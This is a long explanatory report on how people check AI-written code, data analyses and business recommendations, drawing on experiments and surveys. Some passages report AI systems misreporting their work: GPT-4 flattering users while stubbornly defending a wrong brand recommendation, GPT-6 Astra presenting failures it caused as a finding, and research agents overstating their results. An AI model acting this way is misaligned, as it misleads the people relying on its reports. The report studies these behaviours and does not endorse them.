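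Comparing an assertion with the requirements clause by clause works well when a condition is missing. This is how developers noticed that the incorrect assertion for `any_int` did not check that all three numbers were integers. The same strategy can mislead reviewers of `common`, because the documentation requires unique elements and the assertion contains a condition that appears to be about uniqueness. A reviewer can tick off that requirement without noticing that the condition doesn't enforce it.

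A negative example is more conclusive. If a correct result fails the assertion, as [1] does in the case above, the assertion is wrong. The developers used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they were confirming an error they already suspected. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that looked right ("let me think if I can break this", one said), so errors in such assertions are likely to go untested.

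This habit may also explain why catching an error took longer in the main experiment. Participants who became suspicious may have spent the extra time confirming the problem. If so, telling reviewers to slow down would not necessarily help them notice errors.

Of the 50 verdicts, 12 were based at least partly on intuition. Seven of those 12 were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition might not have caused the errors, however, because people may turn to it when an item is already difficult.

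### What reviewers say they do

Surveys of people who review code at work give a more reassuring picture. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of them experienced in reviewing pull requests written mainly by AI. Respondents answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
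|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 53% | 16% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41% | 24% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases themselves | 29% | 55% |
| Block approval if they cannot verify part of the change in time | 19% | 44% |

Overall, 65% of respondents initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% required more evidence before approving them. They reported using about three kinds of checks on average for both, but for AI-written code they were more likely to run or inspect tests or rewrite part of the logic themselves, and less likely to ask for clarification or trust the author's reasoning.

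These differences may be somewhat exaggerated, because each question about AI-written code came directly after the same question about human-written code, which encourages people to contrast the two. Rahman and colleagues also point out that they recorded stated judgements, not behaviour.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution about code that had already passed automated checks. The largest difference was for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For such changes, 146 respondents rated themselves less willing to accept the AI-written version without further explanation than the human-written one, and only 21 rated themselves more willing. Experience with code review made no clear difference.

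A third survey found that many reviewers don't fully understand the code. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and sells an AI code-review tool, so it has an interest in showing that human reviewers are struggling. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say ...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail. Another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

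Few of these organisations can tell how well their reviews work. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks escaped defects, faults that get past review and testing into the live product.

### Whether caution leads to better detection

None of these surveys measured how many errors the respondents catch. The experiment by Kaufman and Murali doesn't show how many they would catch either, because judging an isolated assertion is different from reviewing a whole change in a familiar project. But more than half of Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they approve AI-written code once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves. This method works only if they think of the right cases, and almost nobody in the experiment thought of a repeated value in the first list of `common`.

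Experiments also cast doubt on whether lower trust changes people's judgments. In a study by Singh and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed code changes labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted errors. Their ratings depended on the author's stated seniority but not on whether the author was said to have used AI.

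Other studies summarised by Rahman and colleagues did find that labels had an effect. In one, 28 students checked and repaired code differently when they knew that an AI had written it. So the effect of a label may depend on the task, and reviewers who say they distrust AI do not necessarily review AI-written code more effectively.

Records of actual reviews suggest that caution can also fade. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests by 400 people who had each done at least ten. They divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. The share ending in approval rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise over the same months.

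Yu and colleagues think the rising approval rates look more like habituation, in which people scrutinise code less after many uneventful reviews, than a justified increase in trust. One of their reasons is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would tend to fall as approvals rose even if people read just as carefully. The researchers also had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of the agents' work.

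### Evidence that the code is holding up

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes later reversed did not rise even as output doubled, although one might expect software to get visibly worse if reviewers miss many errors and AI writes most of the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

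The researchers also looked for subtler signs of trouble. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests overall (2.6 times compared with 1.8 times), but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

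The stable rate of reversals does not show that human reviewers were good at finding errors. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%. Better models, automated reviewers or tests could have kept quality up.

Counting reversals also misses many faults. For a change to be reversed, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo it rather than write a fix. An error that leaves a few customers out of a sales report may go unnoticed for months, and when someone does find it, the correction will probably be recorded as an ordinary bug fix. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so they cannot rule out harm to quality.

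A direct comparison of AI-written and human-written programs is more favourable to AI. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux tools from their documentation. The tools included `grep`, which searches text, and `less`, which displays it a page at a time. The researchers then fuzz tested both versions, feeding them large amounts of random or altered input to see whether they crashed or hung. They found 19 distinct failures in the established human-written versions and five in the AI-written ones. Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from existing code libraries they used.

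This is good evidence that AI can write robust software, at least under careful direction. The agents planned, coded and audited in separate stages, with up to 20 rounds of security checks, and an experienced operator resolved ambiguities. They also started from detailed documentation that people had refined over many years. A non-expert who asks for a program in a few sentences gives the AI much less to work from.

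Fuzz testing of this kind does not check whether a program gives the right answer. The AI-written version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer tool, avoided one of the crashes in the human-written version because it handled text more simply. That simpler handling also silently discards accented letters and other characters outside the basic English set when someone types them at the prompt. This is a serious fault for a user with an accented file name, but it does not count as a failure in the results.

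The agents' own tests missed large gaps too, which is a problem for the proposal to review tests instead of code. At one point, 11 of the options in the AI-written `less` did nothing, yet 1,217 of its 1,221 tests passed and four rounds of auditing had not revealed the problem. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that it had any effect.

The AI-written version of `make`, a tool that builds programs from their source code, passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits, but it could build little beyond a simple program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Fixing the problems they found took about another week of work.

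## Checking an AI-written business or data analysis

Shafique and colleagues found the faults in the AI-written `make` by building real software with it. A business analysis is rarely tested this way. If a company follows a recommendation to invest in one of its brands, it may wait a year for results, and it will never see what the same money would have done for another brand.

A reviewer can rerun the calculations in an analysis, but the conclusion usually depends on more than arithmetic. Suppose a retailer asks an AI whether its loyalty scheme makes customers spend more. The AI finds that members spend an average of £62 a month and other customers £40, and concludes that the scheme adds £22 per member. Both averages are right, and the code runs without errors. But people who already shop a lot have more reason to join. If members were spending £60 a month before they joined, the scheme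 may have added only about £2. To notice this, a reviewer has to consider who joined and ask for their earlier spending, which the report doesn't include.

An analysis also comes with reasons for its conclusion, and AI can write good-sounding reasons for a wrong one.

### The experiment at Boston Consulting Group

The best-known evidence on this problem comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Organization Science*, describes the experiment. A first version of the paper came out in September 2023, so many summaries predate the published article.

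The researchers gave 385 of the consultants product-development tasks and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it. The consultants had good reason to try hard, since their performance could affect their bonuses and the firm told supervisors which consultants finished in the top 20%.

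In the product-development tasks, consultants answered 18 questions about launching a new shoe, which included proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the questions and worked about 25% faster. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI gave the answers an average of 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview. That is an improvement of roughly a third, although BCG reported 40%.

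Editing GPT-4's drafts did not seem to help on these tasks. According to BCG, the more consultants changed a draft, the lower the quality of their final text tended to rank. Perry and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their security experiment, where most of the secure answers involved heavy edits. How much someone edits is therefore a poor sign of careful review unless one also knows how good the AI is at the task.

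### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children, on which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Only one brand was the right choice. The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that recommended a brand, gave reasons and suggested ways to improve it.

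The task was difficult because the spreadsheet seemed to be enough to answer the question on its own, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret the figures. GPT-4's first answer was wrong even when its prompt included both the data and the interviews. BCG's explanation is that such models had trouble weighing numbers against nuanced remarks.

Suppose the spreadsheet shows the children's brand growing fastest, but a manager says in an interview that most of the growth came from one bulk order that won't be repeated. Someone who relies on the spreadsheet will recommend the children's brand, and every figure they quote in support will be accurate.

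These are the results that Dell'Acqua and colleagues report for the Kleding case:

| Group | Recommended the right brand | Average time taken | Average coherence rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| With GPT-4 and the overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

Overall, about 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 were right, 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without it. Some summaries misstate this as a fall of 19%, and even the published abstract says that people with AI were "19% less likely" to be correct. The relative fall is about 23%, which is the figure BCG uses. Consultants with GPT-4 were more than twice as likely to recommend the wrong brand (35%, compared with about 15% of those without it).

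The 35% is not a false acceptance rate, because the consultants wrote the notes themselves and some would have chosen the wrong brand without any help. Nearly two thirds of those with GPT-4 got the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. They may have corrected it, or worked out the recommendation on their own and used GPT-4 only for the writing.

Still, the gap between the groups suggests a good deal of overreliance. According to BCG, many participants accepted the wrong answer at face value, and many said in informal conversations that they found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. They probably weren't short of time, because the average consultant with GPT-4 submitted the note with about half an hour left.

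### A warning that did not help

On the Kleding case, consultants who received the prompting overview did worse than those who used GPT-4 without it. BCG describes the overview as a training session of about 30 minutes in which consultants learned good practices for using GPT-4, saw them applied to an example and tried them on the baseline task. For the Kleding case, the session also included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a caution against relying on it heavily for such problems.

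BCG suggests that the training may have made people overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The trained group finished about five minutes sooner, which fits this explanation, but the researchers report no confidence ratings that could test it. Alternatively, practising with GPT-4 may have encouraged people to use it for more of the task, and this may have outweighed the warning.

The evidence that the overview did harm is also weaker than the evidence that GPT-4 did. Both groups with GPT-4 did significantly worse than the group without it, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups had a p-value of 0.082, so it could plausibly be chance. A cautious conclusion is that half an hour of training, including an explicit warning, failed to protect people from a convincing wrong answer.

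### Wrong answers that read well

Two sets of graders, BCG consultants who had not taken part and business students, also rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was, without knowing which brand was the right choice. On average, they gave higher ratings to notes from the groups that chose the wrong brand more often.

These graders were in much the same position as a manager who reads only the finished recommendation. To see how far good writing could mislead such a reader, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated the effect of AI separately for right and wrong answers. Adding those effects to the averages for the group without AI gives approximate ratings for each kind of note:

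| Group | Notes recommending the right brand | Notes recommending the wrong brand |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| With GPT-4 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| With GPT-4 and the overview | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Notes written with GPT-4 that recommended the wrong brand scored about a point higher than notes written without it that recommended the right one. A manager who received one of each and chose the better-argued note would often have invested in the wrong brand.

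In the group with GPT-4 alone, wrong notes scored slightly higher than right ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, because only 105 notes in the whole experiment were wrong, which makes the estimates for them imprecise. But the results from both GPT-4 groups give no sign that a manager could reliably identify wrong notes by how they read.

The graders rated the argument and were not asked whether the recommendation was right. A manager who opened the spreadsheet and read the interviews might have caught the mistake, so the ratings don't show how many managers would have approved a wrong note. They do show that the note is nearly as persuasive to a reader who skips the underlying material, which contains all the evidence against it.

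### Experts who could not see where the model failed

The participants were experts in the relevant sense, since they knew enough to solve the problem. Without AI, about 84% solved it. The researchers had modeled the case on those BCG uses in job interviews, and the consultants had just completed a similar one about Kleding's sales channels.

Most of the consultants, however, were early in their careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less. These newer consultants were about 12 percentage points less likely than the others to choose the right brand, after allowing for which group they were in. But BCG reports that even the top performers on the baseline task did 17% worse with GPT-4.

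The consultants did not know where GPT-4 fails. Dell'Acqua and colleagues named this problem the jagged frontier. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, gave an example in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The models of the time could write a good sonnet, but when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words, they consistently wrote too many or too few. A person would expect the two tasks to be about equally hard. Similarly, nothing about the Kleding case indicated that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

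A new model may succeed at tasks the last one failed, so what a reviewer has learned about an AI's weaknesses goes out of date.

Different people did the shoe tasks and the Kleding case, so the experiment cannot show that consultants trusted GPT-4 on the case because it had just helped them with the shoe tasks. It also cannot show how people without business training would have done. There is little reason to expect them to do better, since they would lack both the consultants' knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the model's weaknesses.

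### Whether the test was unfair to the AI

The researchers deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, so a critic could object that they rigged the result. Mollick writes that such a problem wasn't easy to find, because the AI was surprisingly capable. The team settled on one that exploited the AI's blind spots, so that its answer would be wrong but convincing.

A single case chosen because the AI fails at it cannot show how often AI-written analyses are wrong, or whether consultants do better or worse with AI across all their work. The shoe tasks suggest that AI often helped, even in 2023. The team also wanted a problem that people could solve on their own and a mistake that would look convincing. Many mistakes in everyday work will be easier to spot, so the usual harm from a wrong AI answer may be smaller than 19 points.

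The objection is weaker when the question is whether people notice mistakes, because measuring that requires a task on which the AI makes some. Choosing a task the AI is known to get wrong serves the same purpose as seeding an error. In the experiment, capable people received a wrong but well-argued analysis, and many of them would have done better without it. The experiment's main weakness, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge, is that it covers only one such analysis. A different mistake might have fooled far more people, or hardly any.

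### Asking the AI to defend its analysis

A reviewer who doubts an analysis can ask the AI to justify it. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants did this with GPT-4 on the Kleding brand case. They logged 4,339 prompts and examined how 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's answers. Walsh reports their findings for MIT's business school in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*.

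When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 tended to repeat it with more statistics and supporting detail. If they pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. A reply could include the words "You are correct in your assessment" and still support the original recommendation. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

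*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244 instead of 72. The two figures are probably compatible, because 244 people had GPT-4 for the Kleding case in the main experiment. If the 72 were the ones who tried to check its answer, about 70% of the consultants never challenged it.

These conversations show how GPT-4 replied, but not how much its replies changed anyone's mind. To measure that, researchers would need to compare these consultants with others whose AI expressed doubt or reconsidered its answer. The word "manipulating" in Stackpole's title also suggests an intention that the conversations cannot establish. As BCG points out, GPT-4 produced its reasons after its recommendation, so the recommendation was not based on them. Asking for more reasons may just produce more text that fits the answer already given.

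That is enough to make the AI's defence of its work poor evidence for a reviewer. If the model would confidently justify either brand, its justification doesn't help anyone choose between them. If the AI changes its answer when challenged, that isn't reliable evidence either, because AI models sometimes agree with users who are wrong. Newer models may handle challenges better than GPT-4 did, but a reviewer still needs to check the answer against something outside the conversation, which in the Kleding case meant the spreadsheet and the interview notes.

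### How analysts check data analyses

A data analysis gives a reviewer more to inspect than a recommendation does, because it usually includes code, tables and charts. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) prepared AI-written analyses of realistic questions and watched data analysts check them. The analysts often made quick sanity checks on the data, but Gu and colleagues concluded that understanding an AI-written analysis often requires knowledge of data analysis. For example, the analysts had to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts to verify how the AI had grouped the data and calculated results for each group.

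A sanity check may not be enough to catch a wrong figure. In a hypothetical company, one shop has 1,000 orders averaging £20 and another has 100 orders averaging £50. The manager asks an AI for the average order value, and the AI averages the two shops' figures to get £35. The true average is just under £23, because the 1,100 orders add up to £25,000. But £35 looks reasonable because it lies between £20 and £50, so the manager will approve it unless they know that the shop with more orders should count for more.

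Gu and colleagues' observations help explain how checks go wrong, but they do not give an error rate for reviewers. Ma and colleagues measured reviewing skill more directly by having professionals evaluate a flawed notebook.

The most thorough check is to repeat the analysis independently. Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution* describes a researcher who asked an AI coding assistant to replicate a 2020 study of voting by mail and extend it with new data. The researcher then commissioned Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, to update the same study without AI. Straus collected the new data from primary sources, cleaned and checked it, and wrote his own code.

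An audit like this can expose a plausible but wrong number because the reviewer has another number to compare it with. However, it uses up much of the time that the AI saved, and it requires someone who could have done the analysis themselves, so a manager without that skill would have to commission the audit from someone else.

### What current models still get wrong

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve the Kleding case. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a human employee's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 was so reliable at making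 basic charts that Epoch removed this task from the test and now partly automates it.

One of the failures would be difficult for a non-expert to catch. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own set-up had caused them.

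A manager who recalculated the 22% would find it correct, because the error, as in the Kleding case, was in the conclusion drawn from accurate figures. To find the error, the manager would have to know that such limits exist and check whether the failed runs had reached theirs.

Epoch tested newer models the following month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about asking a model to review its own analysis.

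Epoch's tasks are demanding, so models probably do better on routine business reports. The scores also measure the AI's work, not people's ability to review it. But the remaining faults include testing the wrong things, misinterpreting results and misjudging which findings matter, and a reviewer cannot find these by checking that the code runs or the numbers add up.

A reviewer also cannot rely on an AI's own account of how well it did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to invent a technique for training AI models. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement that human researchers had obtained with a recently published method. Owen and Bye warn in the article's subtitle that the AI "will claim otherwise". Someone who cannot judge the experiments and reads only the agent's summary could easily approve a minor improvement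 as a breakthrough.

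## Why flawed output feels right to the person checking it

People who approve flawed AI work have often looked at it first. Researchers suggest that it may seem right to them because it is long and confidently worded. People may also overrate what they achieve with AI, become less willing to admit that they don't know something, or misjudge how well the work is going. Most of the experiments behind these explanations use quiz questions and logic puzzles instead of code or business reports, so they are better evidence of what causes overconfidence than of how large it would be in a real review.

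### Long explanations and confident wording

People who can't judge the content of an answer can still judge it by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much the wording reveals about whether the answer is right. Participants saw a question with an AI's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. This was a simple form of review, since they had not helped to produce the answer. Most of them lacked the knowledge to answer the harder questions alone.

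A language model also assigns a probability to its own answer, which users don't normally see. The researchers checked how well these hidden probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, and compared the result with participants' estimates. These are the AUC scores, on which 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Questions | Model's hidden probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
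| PaLM 2 (Google) | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but little of that information reached the people reading the explanations.

Participants also overestimated how often the AI was right on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so anyone who expected the AI to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, since expecting the AI to do well should raise confidence in both alike.

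In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right from wrong, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. Incomplete explanations had a similar effect on programmers, making them surer of their verdicts on assertions.

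Participants' confidence also followed the answer's wording. It was highest when the answer began "I am sure", lower with "I am somewhat sure", and lowest with "I am not sure". The researchers then simulated an AI that expresses doubt when its answer is uncertain, by counting only the cases where the wording matched the model's hidden probability. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers did not, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one.

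Psychologists often attribute such effects to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. If a text is easy to follow, readers may think they have understood it or that it must be true. The experiment on length doesn't isolate fluency, because a longer explanation also offers more reasons.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied fluency more closely in *Explaining Too Much*, giving 559 people ten logic problems and an AI assistant. One group saw only GPT-5's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. The summaries made people trust the assistant more and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their scores. A third group, which read the full reasoning of a smaller model, scored lower and overestimated their scores the most, though the change of model makes it hard to attribute these results to the extra text.

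People in all three groups overestimated their scores. In the statistical analysis, how pleasant people found the assistant, not how much they trusted it, mediated the link between seeing the AI's reasoning and overestimation. This fits the fluency explanation, but the causation could also be reversed, since people who think they are doing well may enjoy the task more.

### Overrating results achieved with AI

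Another proposal is that people credit themselves with the AI's performance. The main evidence comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). Participants solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the entrance test for US law schools, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each, and then estimated how many they had got right.

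The first study had no comparison group, so the researchers used earlier results from 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI and averaged 9.5. In the second study, they recruited a comparison group that worked without AI and promised everyone a bonus for an accurate estimate.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
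| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, which is the fairer comparison, the groups with and without AI overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUC 0.62 and 0.61). The first study suggested that AI increases overestimation, because the bias in the researchers' statistical model was about twice as large as in the earlier sample. AI raised people's scores but did not make them better at judging those scores, and the second study found no sign that it made them worse.

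Participants' estimates were also a poor guide to how they had done. In the first study, the 110 weakest performers scored 10.8 on average and the 22 strongest scored 16, but their estimates were only about two points apart (15.3 and 17.7).

Some of the other answers in the first study count against the idea that people took credit for the AI's work. Before the test, participants thought they would get an average of 11.6 problems right on their own, and afterwards they still thought so. But they estimated that ChatGPT would get 17.7 right by itself, when it averaged 13.65. (A few extreme answers probably distort the 17.7, but the subgroups without any also averaged between 17 and 18.) In addition, 59% described relying heavily on the AI, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Participants may therefore have overestimated their joint score because they overrated the AI.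 If so, reminding reviewers of their own limitations would not address the cause, which is their overestimate of the AI's ability.

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The ratings were self-reported, so the correlation may arise because some people overrate both their knowledge and their scores.

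### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A non-expert's most useful verdict is often "I can't judge this", because it prompts someone to find a person who can. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether an AI's answer makes people less willing to admit they don't know.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

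In the first two experiments, participants could ask the AI for advice if they wanted it. The share of "I don't know" responses (including blanks) fell from 36% without AI to 6% with it, and from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also offered some participants money for accuracy. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the shares of questions that people declined to answer:

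| Experiment | Unpaid, without AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, without AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment rule | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The experiment with automatic advice most resembles a review, because a reviewer also sees the AI's answer from the start.

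Paying for accuracy helped only a little. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment with automatic advice, people who were offered money and saw the AI's answers got 14% of the questions right, declined to answer 7% and got about 79% wrong. They lost about 6.5 cents per question. People without AI lost less than one cent per question, mainly because they declined far more often.

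Having money to gain or lose did make people follow the AI less. In the same experiment, it raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people with AI, but made no difference to those without it (27% either way). When advice was optional, people also asked for it less often if money was at stake. They could therefore do better with AI than they did when nothing was at stake.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in only one experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, people's average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy if the scale is read as a percentage. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%.

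Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But participants could hardly have known that, and their past experience with AI may have given them good reason to trust it. More capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right.

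It is also unclear whether people stopped thinking for themselves. Some may have tried to remember the film, failed, and decided that the AI's answer was better than nothing. Others must have given up a correct answer they could have reached alone, because the groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also misjudge how much AI is helping them while they work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on this. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

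Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so even after weeks of direct experience, their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts also wrongly predicted time savings, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The size of the slowdown was uncertain even for the tools of early 2025, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, put the probability of a slowdown between 66% and 79% and found that the data were also compatible with large speedups.

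The slowdown result is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Either result could be due to chance, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

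By mid-2026 the gains may have been much larger. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

None of this shows that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed some of the largest gains. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. The only study METR knew of that had compared perceived and measured gains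 for the same people was its own trial.

The trial measured time, not missed errors, so it is indirect evidence about review. But developers and reviewers both get incomplete feedback. A developer does each task only once, so they never find out how long it would have taken the other way. A reviewer knows which flaws they caught but may never hear about the ones they missed, so even long experience may not correct their confidence.

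### Problems of confidence and problems of effort

Long explanations, overrated scores and misjudged speed are problems of confidence, and can affect people who work carefully. The drop in "I don't know" responses seems to be partly a problem of effort, since people using AI gave more right answers when they had money at stake. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other.

In the experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence, payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, but their confidence hardly changed (75.9 without payment, 73.5 with it). People whom Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurately estimating their scores still overestimated them by nearly four points. In the experiment on wording, by contrast, expressions of doubt improved people's confidence ratings but not their answers.

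*Designing Against Deskilling* describes a test of both kinds of remedy, in which some participants received feedback designed to help them monitor their own thinking, some received a reward for effort, and some received both. Neither remedy reliably helped participants predict their scores more accurately. However, participants slightly underestimated their scores on average, so there was little overconfidence to correct.

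An organisation can try rewarding careful work if its reviewers skim. But reviewers who already read closely and still feel too sure may not benefit from more effort. They need information they can't get from the work itself, such as a record of the flaws they missed.

### When accepting work quickly makes sense

A rival explanation for much of this behaviour is that checking takes time and the AI is usually right. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been aiming for efficiency instead of monitoring every answer.

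A simple calculation shows when this is reasonable. A check is worth making if

*share of work that is flawed × chance that the check finds the flaw × cost of the flaw > cost of the check*

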